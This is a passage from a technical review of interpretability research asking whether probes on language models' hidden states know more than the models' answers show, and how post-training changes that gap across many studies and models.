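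Post-training can also change some attention heads more than others. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that the heads that retrieve an answer hardly differed between base and tuned models, but post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest early heads, which carry the user's stated opinion.

### Probes carried from base to tuned models

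A direction can rotate quite far without disabling a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that the direction separating unsafe requests from safe ones rotated by 17° to 34° between base and instruction-tuned models, but as described earlier, the frozen probes kept their AUROC. The angle was a poor guide to how well they transferred, partly because a probe's score changes only when the hidden states move along its weights.

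The same study tested four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (base models trained further on text written by that stronger reasoning model). Their safety directions rotated by 30° to 35°, and so did directions built from irrelevant labels, such as which arbitrary half of the topics a request came from. The old probes kept 88–98% of the separation between safe and unsafe requests that a new probe could find, more than the 82–86% expected from rotation alone.

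Other frozen probes have done worse. Shire and Kim describe work by Das and Fioretto, who applied probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B to its Instruct version and found lower accuracy at most layers. They also describe a study that followed frozen probes through each stage of post-training in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the accuracy gap between frozen and newly trained probes appeared after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. A third study, of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, found that changes to an already tuned model moved a probe's threshold less than changes to the base model did.

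Whether a frozen probe keeps working after further updates to a tuned model also depends on what it detects. In Duan's tests, 57% of probes for personal data lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, against 8% of probes for refusal. Duan then used ordinary prompts, without labels for which were harmful or private, to fit a map from the updated model's hidden states to the original model's, and applied the old probes to the mapped states. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, whereas random maps did not help. Because the map was fitted without labels, this is further evidence that the information survived the updates.

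### Does a preserved truth direction mean preserved knowledge?

Du and colleagues' results don't show that a tuned model contains as much knowledge as its base model, because the direction t doesn't measure how cleanly true and false statements separate along it. If the average hidden states for true and false statements stay the same but the individual states spread out, t is unchanged and the probe makes more mistakes.

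Easy statements can hide such a loss. The distance between the two groups, measured in units of their spread, is d′, and if the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose post-training lowers d′ by 1 on every kind of question.

| Invented example | d′ before → after | AUROC before → after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
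| Easy statements | 4 → 3 | 0.998 → 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Hard statements | 2 → 1 | 0.921 → 0.760 | 0.161 |

The same damage looks about eleven times larger on hard statements than on easy ones such as "The city of Paris is in France." Poulis and colleagues found much weaker truth directions when a statement required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They tested only tuned models, so it is unknown whether post-training weakened those directions.

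Du and colleagues' probes were least accurate on the assorted scientific facts, but the Instruct model's own probe beat the base model's by 5 points there, so this set shows no sign of a loss. The probe may struggle with these statements because they look unlike the five sets it was trained on, rather than because the models are unsure of the facts.

Du and colleagues' choice of layer raises another doubt. Poulis and colleagues found that layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a transitional stage, where about half of the truth-related variation depends on whether a sentence is negated. When probes trained on positive statements at layers 4 to 10 were tested on negated statements, they ranked false ones above true ones almost every time. None of the six sets in Du and colleagues' probe tests consists of negated statements, so the similarity they found may partly reflect a feature that tracks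 truth only in positive sentences.

Judging a statement is also easier than recalling the fact, because the statement contains the answer. So high probe accuracy on statements is compatible with the drop in recall that Khalil and Mourad found in Gemma 3.

Models may not represent truth in a single way in their hidden states. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that post-training reorganises how models represent different kinds of falsehood, moving the representations of flattering lies away from the rest. The probe's d′ did fall after post-training in Laubrock's test of OLMo 3 on assorted facts, where the AUROC was near 0.9, low enough for a drop to be visible.

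## Do base models already have the gap?

If post-training creates the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy, base models should not have one. Researchers have measured both accuracies in several base models, usually while studying something else. They found a large gap on some tasks and none on others, and the size of the gap depends a lot on how they measured it.

### LLaMA and the 40-point gap

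In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's base model LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. They report "a full 40% difference" between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's generated answers.

They took the probes' training and test data from the benchmark's own lists of answers, which give about three truthful and four false answers to each question. Matching each answer with its question gave 5,918 pairs. They ran each pair through the model and trained a linear probe on each of its 1,024 attention heads to label the pairs as true or false. The best probe labelled 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly.

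Li and colleagues had LLaMA-7B write its own answers, and a GPT-3 model fine-tuned as a judge marked 31.6% of them as true. In a multiple-choice version, the model gave the truthful answer the highest probability on 25.7% of the questions. The probe's accuracy is therefore 52 points higher than that of the written answers and 58 points higher than that of the multiple-choice ones. Neither difference matches the 40-point gap that Li and colleagues report, and they do not say which numbers they subtracted.

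Both differences compare accuracy on two different tasks. The probe judges one answer at a time, so guessing would score 50% and always replying "false" would score about 56%. Guessing would score only about 20% at picking the one truthful answer from a list with four false ones. As a rough estimate, if the probe's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, its 83.3% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9, and it would rank the truthful answer above four false ones about 77% of the time.

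That would leave a gap of about 50 points, but this estimate is probably too high. It assumes that the probe separates answers to the same question as well as answers to different questions. Li and colleagues also split the pairs at random, so the probe could have been trained on some answers to a question and tested on others.

The prompts differed too. Before writing answers, the model received some trivia examples and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, while the probe's input was only a question and an answer.

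Changing the prompt recovered much of the difference. When Li and colleagues added some TruthfulQA questions and answers to the prompt, the share of true answers rose from 31.6% to 49.5%. Their own method reached 49.1% by adding a vector to the outputs of the 48 best heads, in the direction associated with truthful answers. On multiple choice, the examples raised accuracy to 32.5%, while the method left it almost unchanged at 25.9%.

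So LLaMA-7B probably did have a gap on misconceptions, but 40 points is not a reliable measure of it. Li and colleagues also tested the answers of Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned models made from LLaMA-7B, but did not report probe accuracy for either.

### Trivia, maths and pronouns

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They had the models answer questions from ten datasets in free text, then trained probes to predict whether each answer was right.

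Their main finding was that the hidden state is more informative at the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", than at the end of the sentence. The table compares the AUROC of a probe on the last token of the answer with that of the best of fourteen scores that need only the model's outputs, such as the lowest probability of any token in the answer. It covers only the two base models. Picking the best score after seeing the results gives the output-based scores an advantage over the probe.

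| Task | Mistral 7B base: probe | best output score | Llama 3 8B base: probe | best output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Questions combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Who played a role in a film | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Maths word problems | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Pronouns and gender stereotypes (Winobias) | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
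| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

The probe has no advantage over either base model's outputs on trivia, but it has a clear one on maths. On Winobias, which asks which of two people a pronoun refers to, the output scores are close to chance, while the probe is right most of the time. For example, in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" is the developer, but a model that relies on stereotypes may choose the designer.

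An error probe could do well on Winobias just by recognising the sentences that go against a stereotype, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Orgad and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which recognising hard questions doesn't help. They sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose the one it rated most likely to be correct.

The paper's main text gives the results for the instruction-tuned Mistral, where the probe raised accuracy from 63% to 71% on TriviaQA and from 55% to 70% on maths. The appendix gives the results for the base models, which are quite different. In the table, "greedy" is the answer the model gives by always taking the most likely next token, and "majority" is the most common answer among the 30 samples.

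| Task | Model | Greedy | Majority | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mistral base | 63% | 65% | 62% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral Instruct | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | Llama base | 66% | 68% | 68% |
| TriviaQA | Llama Instruct | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Maths | Mistral base | 25% | 49% | 60% |
| Maths | Mistral Instruct | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| Maths | Llama base | 30% | 62% | 70% |
| Maths | Llama Instruct | 89% | 91% | 91% |
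| Winobias | Mistral base | 69% | 62% | 83% |
| Winobias | Mistral Instruct | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| Winobias | Llama base | 73% | 66% | 84% |
| Winobias | Llama Instruct | 75% | 76% | 83% |

On trivia, the probe did no better than a majority vote in either base model. It helped on questions where the model usually gave one wrong answer but sometimes gave the right one. For the Mistral base model, accuracy on these questions was 3% with a majority vote, 20% with a sample picked at random, and 27% with the probe. But losses on questions that the model mostly answered correctly roughly cancelled the gains. On those questions, the probe sometimes chose a wrong sample, and accuracy fell from 98% to 91%.

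On maths, the probe beat the base models' greedy answers by 35 points for Mistral and 40 for Llama, mostly because the greedy answers were a weak baseline. Majority voting, which needs no access to hidden states, beat them by 24 and 32 points, and even a random sample did better than the greedy answer. The probe added 11 points over majority voting for Mistral and 8 for Llama.

Winobias provides the best evidence of a gap in these base models. Voting made the answers worse, and the probe beat the greedy answers by 14 and 11 points. A probe that only avoided stereotyped answers could not have achieved this lead, because it would also reject those answers when they are correct.

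The probe had the advantage of labelled examples from the same dataset, which voting lacked. Orgad and colleagues also prompted the base and instruction-tuned models differently, so the differences between the models' rows in the table may come from the prompt as well as from post-training.

### A task with the answer in the prompt

When a model fails a trivia question, it may never have learned the fact. A binding task avoids this problem by supplying the answer in the prompt. Each prompt pairs nouns with action words, for example "lantern: fold" and "anchor: paint". After some distracting tokens, it ends with a query such as "The task for lantern is:". The pairings are new in every prompt, so the model cannot answer from memory.

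In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested 16 models, 15 of them base models, with 600 prompts per run. They used eight pairs and 64 random distractor tokens. An answer counted as correct if the right word had the highest score among 25 possible action words. They used a third of the prompts to train the probe, a third to choose its layer and a third for the final test.

Their main result covers only the prompts that each model got wrong. On those prompts, the probe found the right word 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight listed words at random. Two models, including the only instruction-tuned one, made too few errors to include, so this result comes entirely from 14 base models.

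Scoring the probe only on the model's errors leaves out cases where the model is right and the probe is wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues also tested the probe by asking about each of the eight nouns in every list, which measures its accuracy independently of the model's errors. The probe looks less impressive when that accuracy is compared with the model's own.

| Base model | Answer accuracy | Probe accuracy, all queries | Probe accuracy on the model's errors |
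|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 25.9% | 71.4% | 63.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 37.4% | 66.2% | 52.9% |
| OPT 1.3B | 53.5% | 75.2% | 65.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23.0% | 37.9% | 33.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 68.7% | 74.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 27.3% | 21.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.1% | 51.5% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.9% | 97.8% | too few errors |

The probe was more accurate than the model's answers by more than five points in eight of the 15 base models. In five others the two were within two points, and in Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-Coder the answers were more accurate by about six points. Although less accurate overall, the Qwen2.5 7B probe was right on more than a quarter of the prompts the model got wrong. The probes might have done better with more data, since 400 training prompts provide only about 16 examples of each action word.

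In some of these models, the information the probe finds can also be used to correct the model's answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of the prompt and pushed it away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, without using the correct answer. In a version of the task with six pairs, this raised the accuracy of Pythia 1.4B from 32% to 75%. The push towards the probe's answer corrected 67% of the model's errors, while a push of the same size in a random direction corrected 8%.

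### The gap grows during pretraining

Pythia is a family of open base models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Ravulapalli and Chadha used these checkpoints to track how the gap developed, with six pairs in each prompt. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, probe accuracy rose from 26% at the first checkpoint to 97% at the last, while answer accuracy reached only 61%, leaving a gap of 36 points. On the prompts that the final model got wrong, the probe was right 95% of the time. These figures imply that the answer was right and the probe wrong on only about 1% of all prompts, so almost all of the disagreements were on prompts where only the probe was right.

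The gap grew by about 18 points for each tenfold increase in training steps, with an interval of 13 to 28 points. At that rate, it would widen by nearly 40 points between step 1,000 and the final step, 143,000. Both curves seem to start rising at about the same time, but they rise at different rates and end at different levels.

These figures come from a second implementation of the experiment that shares no analysis code with the first. In the first, probe accuracy also rose in the 1-billion, 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models, but ended at 65–71%. The exact size of the gap therefore depends on the set-up. In the smallest models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, the probe never did reliably better than picking a listed word at random.

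Ravulapalli and Chadha found no advantage for the final hidden state over the output scores on the final checkpoint's errors, but both classifiers performed near chance. On 193 errors, the classifier on hidden states was right 14% of the time and the one on output scores 18%, while guessing at random among the six listed words would be right 17% of the time. Since neither classifier recovered the binding, the result is little evidence about whether the output scores had lost it. The classifiers were also tested on prompts worded differently from those they were trained on.

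The probes that show the large gap also read an earlier layer. By the end of pretraining, the probe on Pythia 1.4B's best layer was 32 points more accurate than the one on its final layer. Middle-layer probes can therefore be much more accurate than the model's answers even if there is no gap between the final hidden state and the output scores. The binding may become harder to read in later layers, although Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this does not prove it disappears.

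The correct word had the model's second-highest score in only 43 of the 193 errors in that comparison, so most of the errors were not near misses either.

Truth probes also improve during pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* reports that, across OLMo-3 7B checkpoints, the error of a truth probe fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and was 0.111 in the released base model. These measurements cover only the probe, so they don't show whether the model's answers improved as fast.

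### The model that always says yes

Villuri and colleagues give the most complete account of what makes up a gap, although most of their models are instruction-tuned. They rewrite 30 logical proofs for 20 topics each, giving 600 sets of premises. Each set has a true conclusion and a false one that differs by a single edit, usually a reversal such as "is" to "is not". The model is asked whether the conclusion follows. They train the probe on 29 proofs, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every proof.

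The instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions and to another 503 false ones built by fixed rules. Swapping the order of the options did not change this. The probe had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.89 for the answer margin. The interval for the difference is 0.057 to 0.096, so it is not just noise.

Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81% by moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9, a value they chose on 29 proofs and applied to the thirtieth. Using the median margin as the cut-off gave the same 81% without any labels, because half of the conclusions were valid.

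The probe was 40 points more accurate than the answers. The misplaced cut-off accounts for 31 of those points, and the other 9 come from information that the margin did not capture. In the instruction-tuned 4B model, where the cut-off was already well placed, the probe was 95.0% accurate and the answers 93.2%.

It is less clear that the probe detects logical validity. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe could still separate true conclusions from false ones with an AUROC of 0.82, because many false conclusions are implausible on their own. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped. In those cases, the AUROC was 0.59 without premises and 0.92 with them.

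A maze task removes this shortcut. An ant moves a few units at a time in different directions, and the model has to answer whether the ant ends at a given position. Each false position is the correct end of another path, so the position alone doesn't show that it is false. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. With two or three moves, the AUROC was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe; with four to six moves, it was 0.54 and 0.58. The probe therefore had a modest lead when the model could partly work out the answer, but was close to chance when it could not.

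Small changes in wording can also create or remove this kind of gap. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model and prompt, across five models, that used meaningful labels such as YES and NO. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), but there was much less change in how well the margin ranked the conclusions.

Villuri and colleagues then ran the base versions of two Qwen3 models, with a prompt suited to text completion. The 0.6B base model also answered YES almost every time. Its margin averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero and had an AUROC of 0.91. The 4B base model had a well-placed cut-off, at −0.2 standard deviations, and answered 91.4% of the questions correctly. They conclude that preference training did not cause the bias towards YES.

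For these base models, they report the margin but no probe score. The result still implies a gap in the 0.6B model. The margin is a linear classifier on the final hidden state, so a probe could learn it. Assuming normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.91 allows about 83% accuracy at the best cut-off, but the model's answers were right only about half the time. The same calculation for the instruction-tuned model gives 80%, close to the 81% that Villuri and colleagues obtained. It is still unknown whether the base model's hidden states also contain information that the margin lacks, as the instruction-tuned model's do.

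Villuri and colleagues go further and call the bias a property of small pretrained models that disappears with scale, but two sizes of one model family are limited evidence for that claim. The bias was larger in the tuned 0.6B model, at 4.6 standard deviations. Because the prompt had also changed, they leave open whether post-training made the bias worse.

### How firm is the evidence?

Some base models clearly have the gap, and post-training cannot have caused it in those models. The binding results are the strongest evidence, because probe accuracy rose during pretraining in two implementations, and steering the model with the probe's output corrected many of its errors. But the task is artificial, and the largest gaps are in Pythia and OPT, which are old and small. On the same task, Qwen2.5 7B's answers were more accurate than the probe's.

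The gap is also fairly well established for pronouns, where the probe beat both greedy answers and voting in two base models, and for maths, where it beat voting by about ten points. For logical conclusions, the base-model evidence comes from one very small model, and a better cut-off would close most or all of the gap seen in its margin. That model had an even larger gap on the German, Chinese and English sentences that Lu and colleagues used, but there were only 48 sentences and the probe relied partly on memorised verbs.

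Much of the discussion of hidden knowledge began with factual recall, but the evidence for a gap there in base models is weak. In Orgad and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment, output probabilities detected errors as well as the probe did, and choosing answers with the probe was no better than voting. Gekhman and colleagues found a 40% relative gap in instruction-tuned models, but they used different questions and a different measure, and nobody has applied their measure to the base versions of those models. Post-training may create a gap in factual recall, or Orgad and colleagues' experiment may just have been less sensitive to one.

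## Does post-training widen or narrow the gap?

The gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy is smaller after post-training in most of the matched pairs tested. Often it shrinks because the probe does worse, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better answers. The evidence is thin. Lu and colleagues compared five pairs on 48 sentences, and Ravulapalli and Chadha followed two OLMo models through post-training on an artificial task. Most other studies of matched pairs measure either probe accuracy or answer accuracy, but not both.

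### Five pairs on 48 sentences

Lu and colleagues asked models who is to leave in sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" (Mary) and "John promised Mary to leave" (John). Their answer score averages the results from two formats, a direct question and a choice between two paraphrases. The scores for the output matrix and the probes come from the best layer, and guessing gives 50% on every measure.

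In the table, the base model's figure comes before each arrow and the tuned model's after it. The share expressed corrects for guessing.

| Pair | Answers (%) | Output matrix (%) | Best probe (%) | Gap (points) | Share expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.4 → 51.0 | 70.8 → 66.7 | 93.8 → 83.3 | 34.4 → 32.3 | 21% → 3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.8 → 77.1 | not given | 98.6 → 95.8 | 27.8 → 18.8 | 43% → 59% |
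| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.3 → 51.0 | 68.8 → 58.3 | 81.2 → 62.5 | 24.0 → 11.5 | 23% → 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.8 → 70.8 | not given | 95.8 → 75.0 | 25.0 → 4.2 | 45% → 83% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2 → 46.9 | 60.4 → 58.3 | 60.4 → 66.7 | 4.2 → 19.8 | 60% → below zero |

The gap narrowed in four of the five pairs and widened in Gemma. The share expressed rose only in the two larger pairs, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. It fell in the other three, dropping below zero in Gemma because the tuned model's answers were worse than guessing.

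In Qwen3-0.6B the gap narrowed by 2.1 points, which is one sentence out of 48. The probe got 45 sentences right in the base model and 40 in the tuned model, while answer accuracy fell by the equivalent of four sentences. The direction of this change depends on the random seed used to train the probe, and the table uses the first of three seeds. Averaged over all three, the probe scored 92.4% in the base model and 84.7% in the tuned model, and the gap widened slightly, from 33.0 to 33.7 points. With the third seed alone, the probe scored 89.6% in both models and the gap widened by 8 points.

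Lu and colleagues conclude that tuning hurt the answers of Qwen3-0.6B more than its hidden states, because the answers lost 14.1% of their accuracy and the probe lost 11.2%. In percentage points, the probe lost more (10.5 against 8.4). Neither comparison allows for the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Counting only accuracy above 50%, the answers lost 89% and the probe 24%, which seems to support their conclusion more strongly. For Llama-3.2-1B, they conclude that the probe lost more (23% against 11%), but after the same correction the answers lost 86% and the probe 60%. The answers then lost more in both models, although the tuned Llama's probe score of 62.5% is low enough to be luck, given that it is the best of many probes.

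The larger pairs behaved differently. In Qwen3-1.7B, answer accuracy rose 6 points and probe accuracy fell 3, so the gap narrowed mostly because the answers improved, as one would hope. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap nearly closed only because probe accuracy fell 21 points (ten sentences), while answer accuracy did not change.

Gemma's gap widened because of the German sentences, where answer accuracy fell from 59.4% to 31.2% and probe accuracy rose from 62.5% to 81.2%. This took the German gap from 3 points to 50. The English gap rose by 9 points and the Chinese gap fell by 9, so those changes cancel. Each language has only 16 sentences. The base model's probe is also too weak to be a useful baseline, since its accuracy averaged 56.9% over the three seeds and was 47.9% with one of them.

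### A change in which name the model prefers

The largest gap in the study is 65 points, in the tuned Qwen3-0.6B on direct questions about "promised" sentences. The gap was 22 points in the base model, so post-training seems to have tripled it on these sentences. On "told" sentences, the gap fell from 54 points to 26.

| Direct questions, Qwen3-0.6B | Base: answers | Base: probe | Tuned: answers | Tuned: probe |
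|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John told Mary to leave" | 37.5% | 91.7% | 58.3% | 84.7% |
| "John promised Mary to leave" | 70.8% | 93.1% | 25.0% | 90.3% |

The right answer is the second name in "told" sentences and the first name in "promised" sentences. Given the accuracies, the base model must have chosen the first name in 32 of the 48 sentences and the tuned model in only 16. Post-training shifted the model's preference from the first name to the second, which accounts for most of the change in each row. Lu and colleagues blame a shortcut in which the model picks the noun nearest to "leave". That fits the tuned model but not the base model, which favoured the first name on these questions.

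Answer accuracy also depends on the order in which a prompt lists the two options. When Lu and colleagues averaged over both orders, in two versions of the test, the base model scored 53.1% and 55.2% and the tuned model 50.0% and 56.2%. The 8-point loss in answer accuracy therefore shrinks to 3 points in one version and becomes a 1-point gain in the other. Averaging made a larger difference for Qwen3-14B Instruct, which Lu and colleagues use to argue that the gap persists in bigger models. Its answers scored 79.2% in the main test but 91.7% and 93.8% with the order averaged, which cuts the gap from 21 points to 6–8, since the probe scored 100%. They did not test the 14B base model, so it's unknown whether post-training had any effect at that size.

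### What the syntax probes learned

The probes on the smaller models relied heavily on memorised verbs, and the choice of sentences made this easy. The 24 "promised" sentences use only nine verbs, while the 24 "told" sentences use 23. A probe could learn a short list of "promised" verbs and choose the second name whenever it meets any other verb. That rule would get as many as 44 of the 48 sentences right without using sentence structure. The best probe on the base version of Qwen3-0.6B got 45 right.

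The table gives the probe accuracies that Lu and colleagues found on the "promised" sentences:

| Model | Usual test | Verb left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 90.3% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 62.5% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-4 E4B base | 61.1% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 75.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 98.6% | 97.2% |

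The verb-list rule would produce scores far below 50%, because it treats every unfamiliar verb as a "told" verb. Lu and colleagues report that the "told" sentences pass the check in every model. But passing is weak evidence, because nearly every "told" verb occurs only once, so the usual test already leaves it out.

There is good evidence that a probe picks up the grammatical relation only for the 14B model, which has no paired base model. For the small pairs, a lower probe score after tuning may mean only that the verb's identity became harder to extract at the tokens Lu and colleagues used. They did not run this check on Qwen3-1.7B or Llama-3.2-3B, where the gap narrowed most clearly.

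### A later layer controls the answer

Lu and colleagues also used patching to find the layer at which hidden states determine the answer. They patched hidden states from one sentence (the donor) into another of the same language and type, and counted how often this turned a wrong answer into a right one. To separate the effect of useful information from the effect of disturbance, they subtracted the rate for donors that the model had answered wrongly.

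In the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, the effect on "promised" questions peaked at +0.21 in layers 18 to 20, and the best probe was at layer 18. In the tuned version, the best probe was at layer 16, but the effect dipped to −0.05 at layer 20 and peaked at +0.37 at layer 26. So in the tuned version, a probe could extract the answer about ten layers before the hidden states had much influence on the model's reply. This agrees with Zhou's finding that tuned models settle on their next token in later layers.

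The experiment's two other models don't show whether post-training caused the shift, because each was tested in only one version. Llama-3.2-1B, tested only as a base model, peaked near the best probe layer. Qwen3-14B, tested only as a tuned model, peaked ten layers later. The curves are also unstable. On "told" questions, the curve for the tuned Qwen3-0.6B swung from −0.35 at layers 22–24 to +0.35 at layer 26. Lu and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the model has not yet settled on a name, but 24 sentences are few for a curve that varies this much.

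Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction, at any strength, corrected none of the tuned model's 18 wrong answers to "promised" questions. A direction that mainly identifies verbs might well have no effect on the answer, so this result doesn't show whether the model uses some other representation of who is leaving.

### OLMo 2 from stage to stage

Ravulapalli and Chadha ran the binding task, in which the prompt contains the answer, on the four released checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, using the same set-up and 400 prompts for each.

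| Checkpoint | Wrong answers out of 400 | Answer accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 194 | 51.5% | 78.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 58 | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| After DPO | 49 | 87.8% | about the same |
| Final, after reinforcement learning | 48 | 88.0% | about the same |

Supervised fine-tuning raised answer accuracy by 34 points and probe accuracy by 17, which would narrow the gap from 27 points to 10. The later stages had little effect, and the drop from 58 errors to 48 could be due to chance.

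Ravulapalli and Chadha do not make clear whether their probe figures cover all prompts or only the ones the model got wrong. If they cover only the wrong ones, readers can't calculate the gap, but the probe was still right and the answer wrong on about 153 prompts before supervised fine-tuning and 55 after it. The gap also can't exceed the model's error rate, because the probe can't beat the answers on questions the model already gets right. The final model made 48 errors in 400, so its gap is at most 12 points.

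The size of the base model's gap is less certain. In the earlier study, which used lists of eight pairs, Ravulapalli and colleagues found a gap of only 6 points for the same base model. Its answer accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 94.3% for the tuned model. Post-training greatly improved the answers in both studies.

The probe's ranking of the candidate words also came closer to the model's, with the rank correlation rising from 0.37 in the base model to 0.67 after supervised fine-tuning. A plausible explanation is that instruction data contain many requests whose answers depend on details in the prompt, so fine-tuning trains the skill the task tests. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't test this explanation, and they warn that their comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one training objective.

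The paper also discloses the limits of its records. Its original summary of the stage-by-stage results was copied from a measurement log. A script can recompute the figures from raw files, but the paper's source package includes neither the script nor the files. Some figures for the base and final models come from a table covering 30 models, and the code that generated the table was not released. The stage-by-stage results come from one model family and one random seed.

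### Reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning

The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the four original versions each trained on about 105,000 prompts, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction-following or a general mix. These models show the effect of reward training alone, but they are not typical assistants.

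Ravulapalli and Chadha followed the code version through 2,400 training steps, testing it on lists of ten pairs. Answer accuracy fell from 59.0% to 51.0%. With 300 prompts per checkpoint, the fall is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

The change in the gap depends on the probe. The frozen probe lost 15 points over the run, and the gap narrowed from 27 points to 20. With the refitted probe, which lost 7, the gap went from 27 points to 28. Elsewhere in the paper, Ravulapalli and Chadha report that a refitted probe on this run showed no trend, in which case the gap widened by about as much as answer accuracy declined. They don't reconcile the two refitted-probe results. All three calculations assume that the probe and answer figures come from comparable prompts.

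Measured with refitted probes, the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy stayed the same or widened after post-training. Steering the model towards the probe's answer recovered part of the lost answer accuracy.

Reinforcement learning can also improve both answer accuracy and probe performance. In the student project *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) took a Qwen2.5-0.5B model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and rewarded it for solving puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. After 100 steps, the model's accuracy had risen from 28.6% to 53.5%, and the AUROC of a probe that predicts whether a solution is correct had risen from 0.912 to 0.982.

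The hidden states did not keep marking a right answer as correct after the model abandoned it. In 490 attempts, the model wrote a correct equation and then replaced it with a wrong one. The probe's average score was 0.86 at the correct equation and 0.15 at the wrong one, close to the 0.09 for attempts that were wrong from start to finish. The result comes from one very small model. The project includes no base model, so the result shows only what reinforcement learning added to supervised fine-tuning.

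### Wrong answers with the right one in reach

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied the output probabilities behind wrong answers in 18 Qwen and Llama models, half of them base models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. They tested each model on 3,000 trivia and search questions. For each wrong answer, they added up the probability the model gave, at its first token, to all accepted names for the right answer. They counted the error as a commitment failure if the total was 20% or more.

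In the tuned models, between 16% and 47% of errors were commitment failures, and the share grew with model size. The main text reports these rates only for tuned models. The appendix includes the base models, and in the five usable pairs, the base and tuned models have similar rates.

| Pair | Answer accuracy: base → tuned | Errors with at least 20% on the right answer | Errors that also began with a wrong token |
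|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% → 14.8% | 18% → 16% | 1.7% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.8% → 31.4% | 27% → 28% | 3.6% → 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% → 32.8% | 27% → 33% | 5.5% → 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.5% → 44.7% | 40% → 47% | 11.2% → 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34.3% → 36.4% | 42% → 41% | 6.0% → 6.0% |

The other four base models, from the Qwen3.5 family, scored between 1% and 3%. Most of them started their replies with a line break, two of them with a probability above 90%, so their first token doesn't indicate their answer.

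The last column, partly calculated from the counts in Yeom and colleagues, is the better evidence that the model could have answered correctly. About 80% of the tuned models' commitment failures began with a correct token but then went wrong, as when the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". In that case, the probability on "Adam" may have reflected Levine from the start. The remaining failures began with the wrong token although the right answer had substantial support. They make up a larger share of errors after tuning in the three smaller Llama pairs, but not in the two largest pairs.

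The comparison also depends on the 20% cut-off. For Llama 3.1 70B, a cut-off of 10% gives 56% for the base model and 54% for the tuned one, while a cut-off of 40% gives 20% and 37%. For Qwen2.5 72B, the figures are 55% and 44% with the 10% cut-off, and 27% and 36% with the 40% cut-off. When they are wrong, base models more often give the right answer a small probability, and tuned models more often give it a large one.

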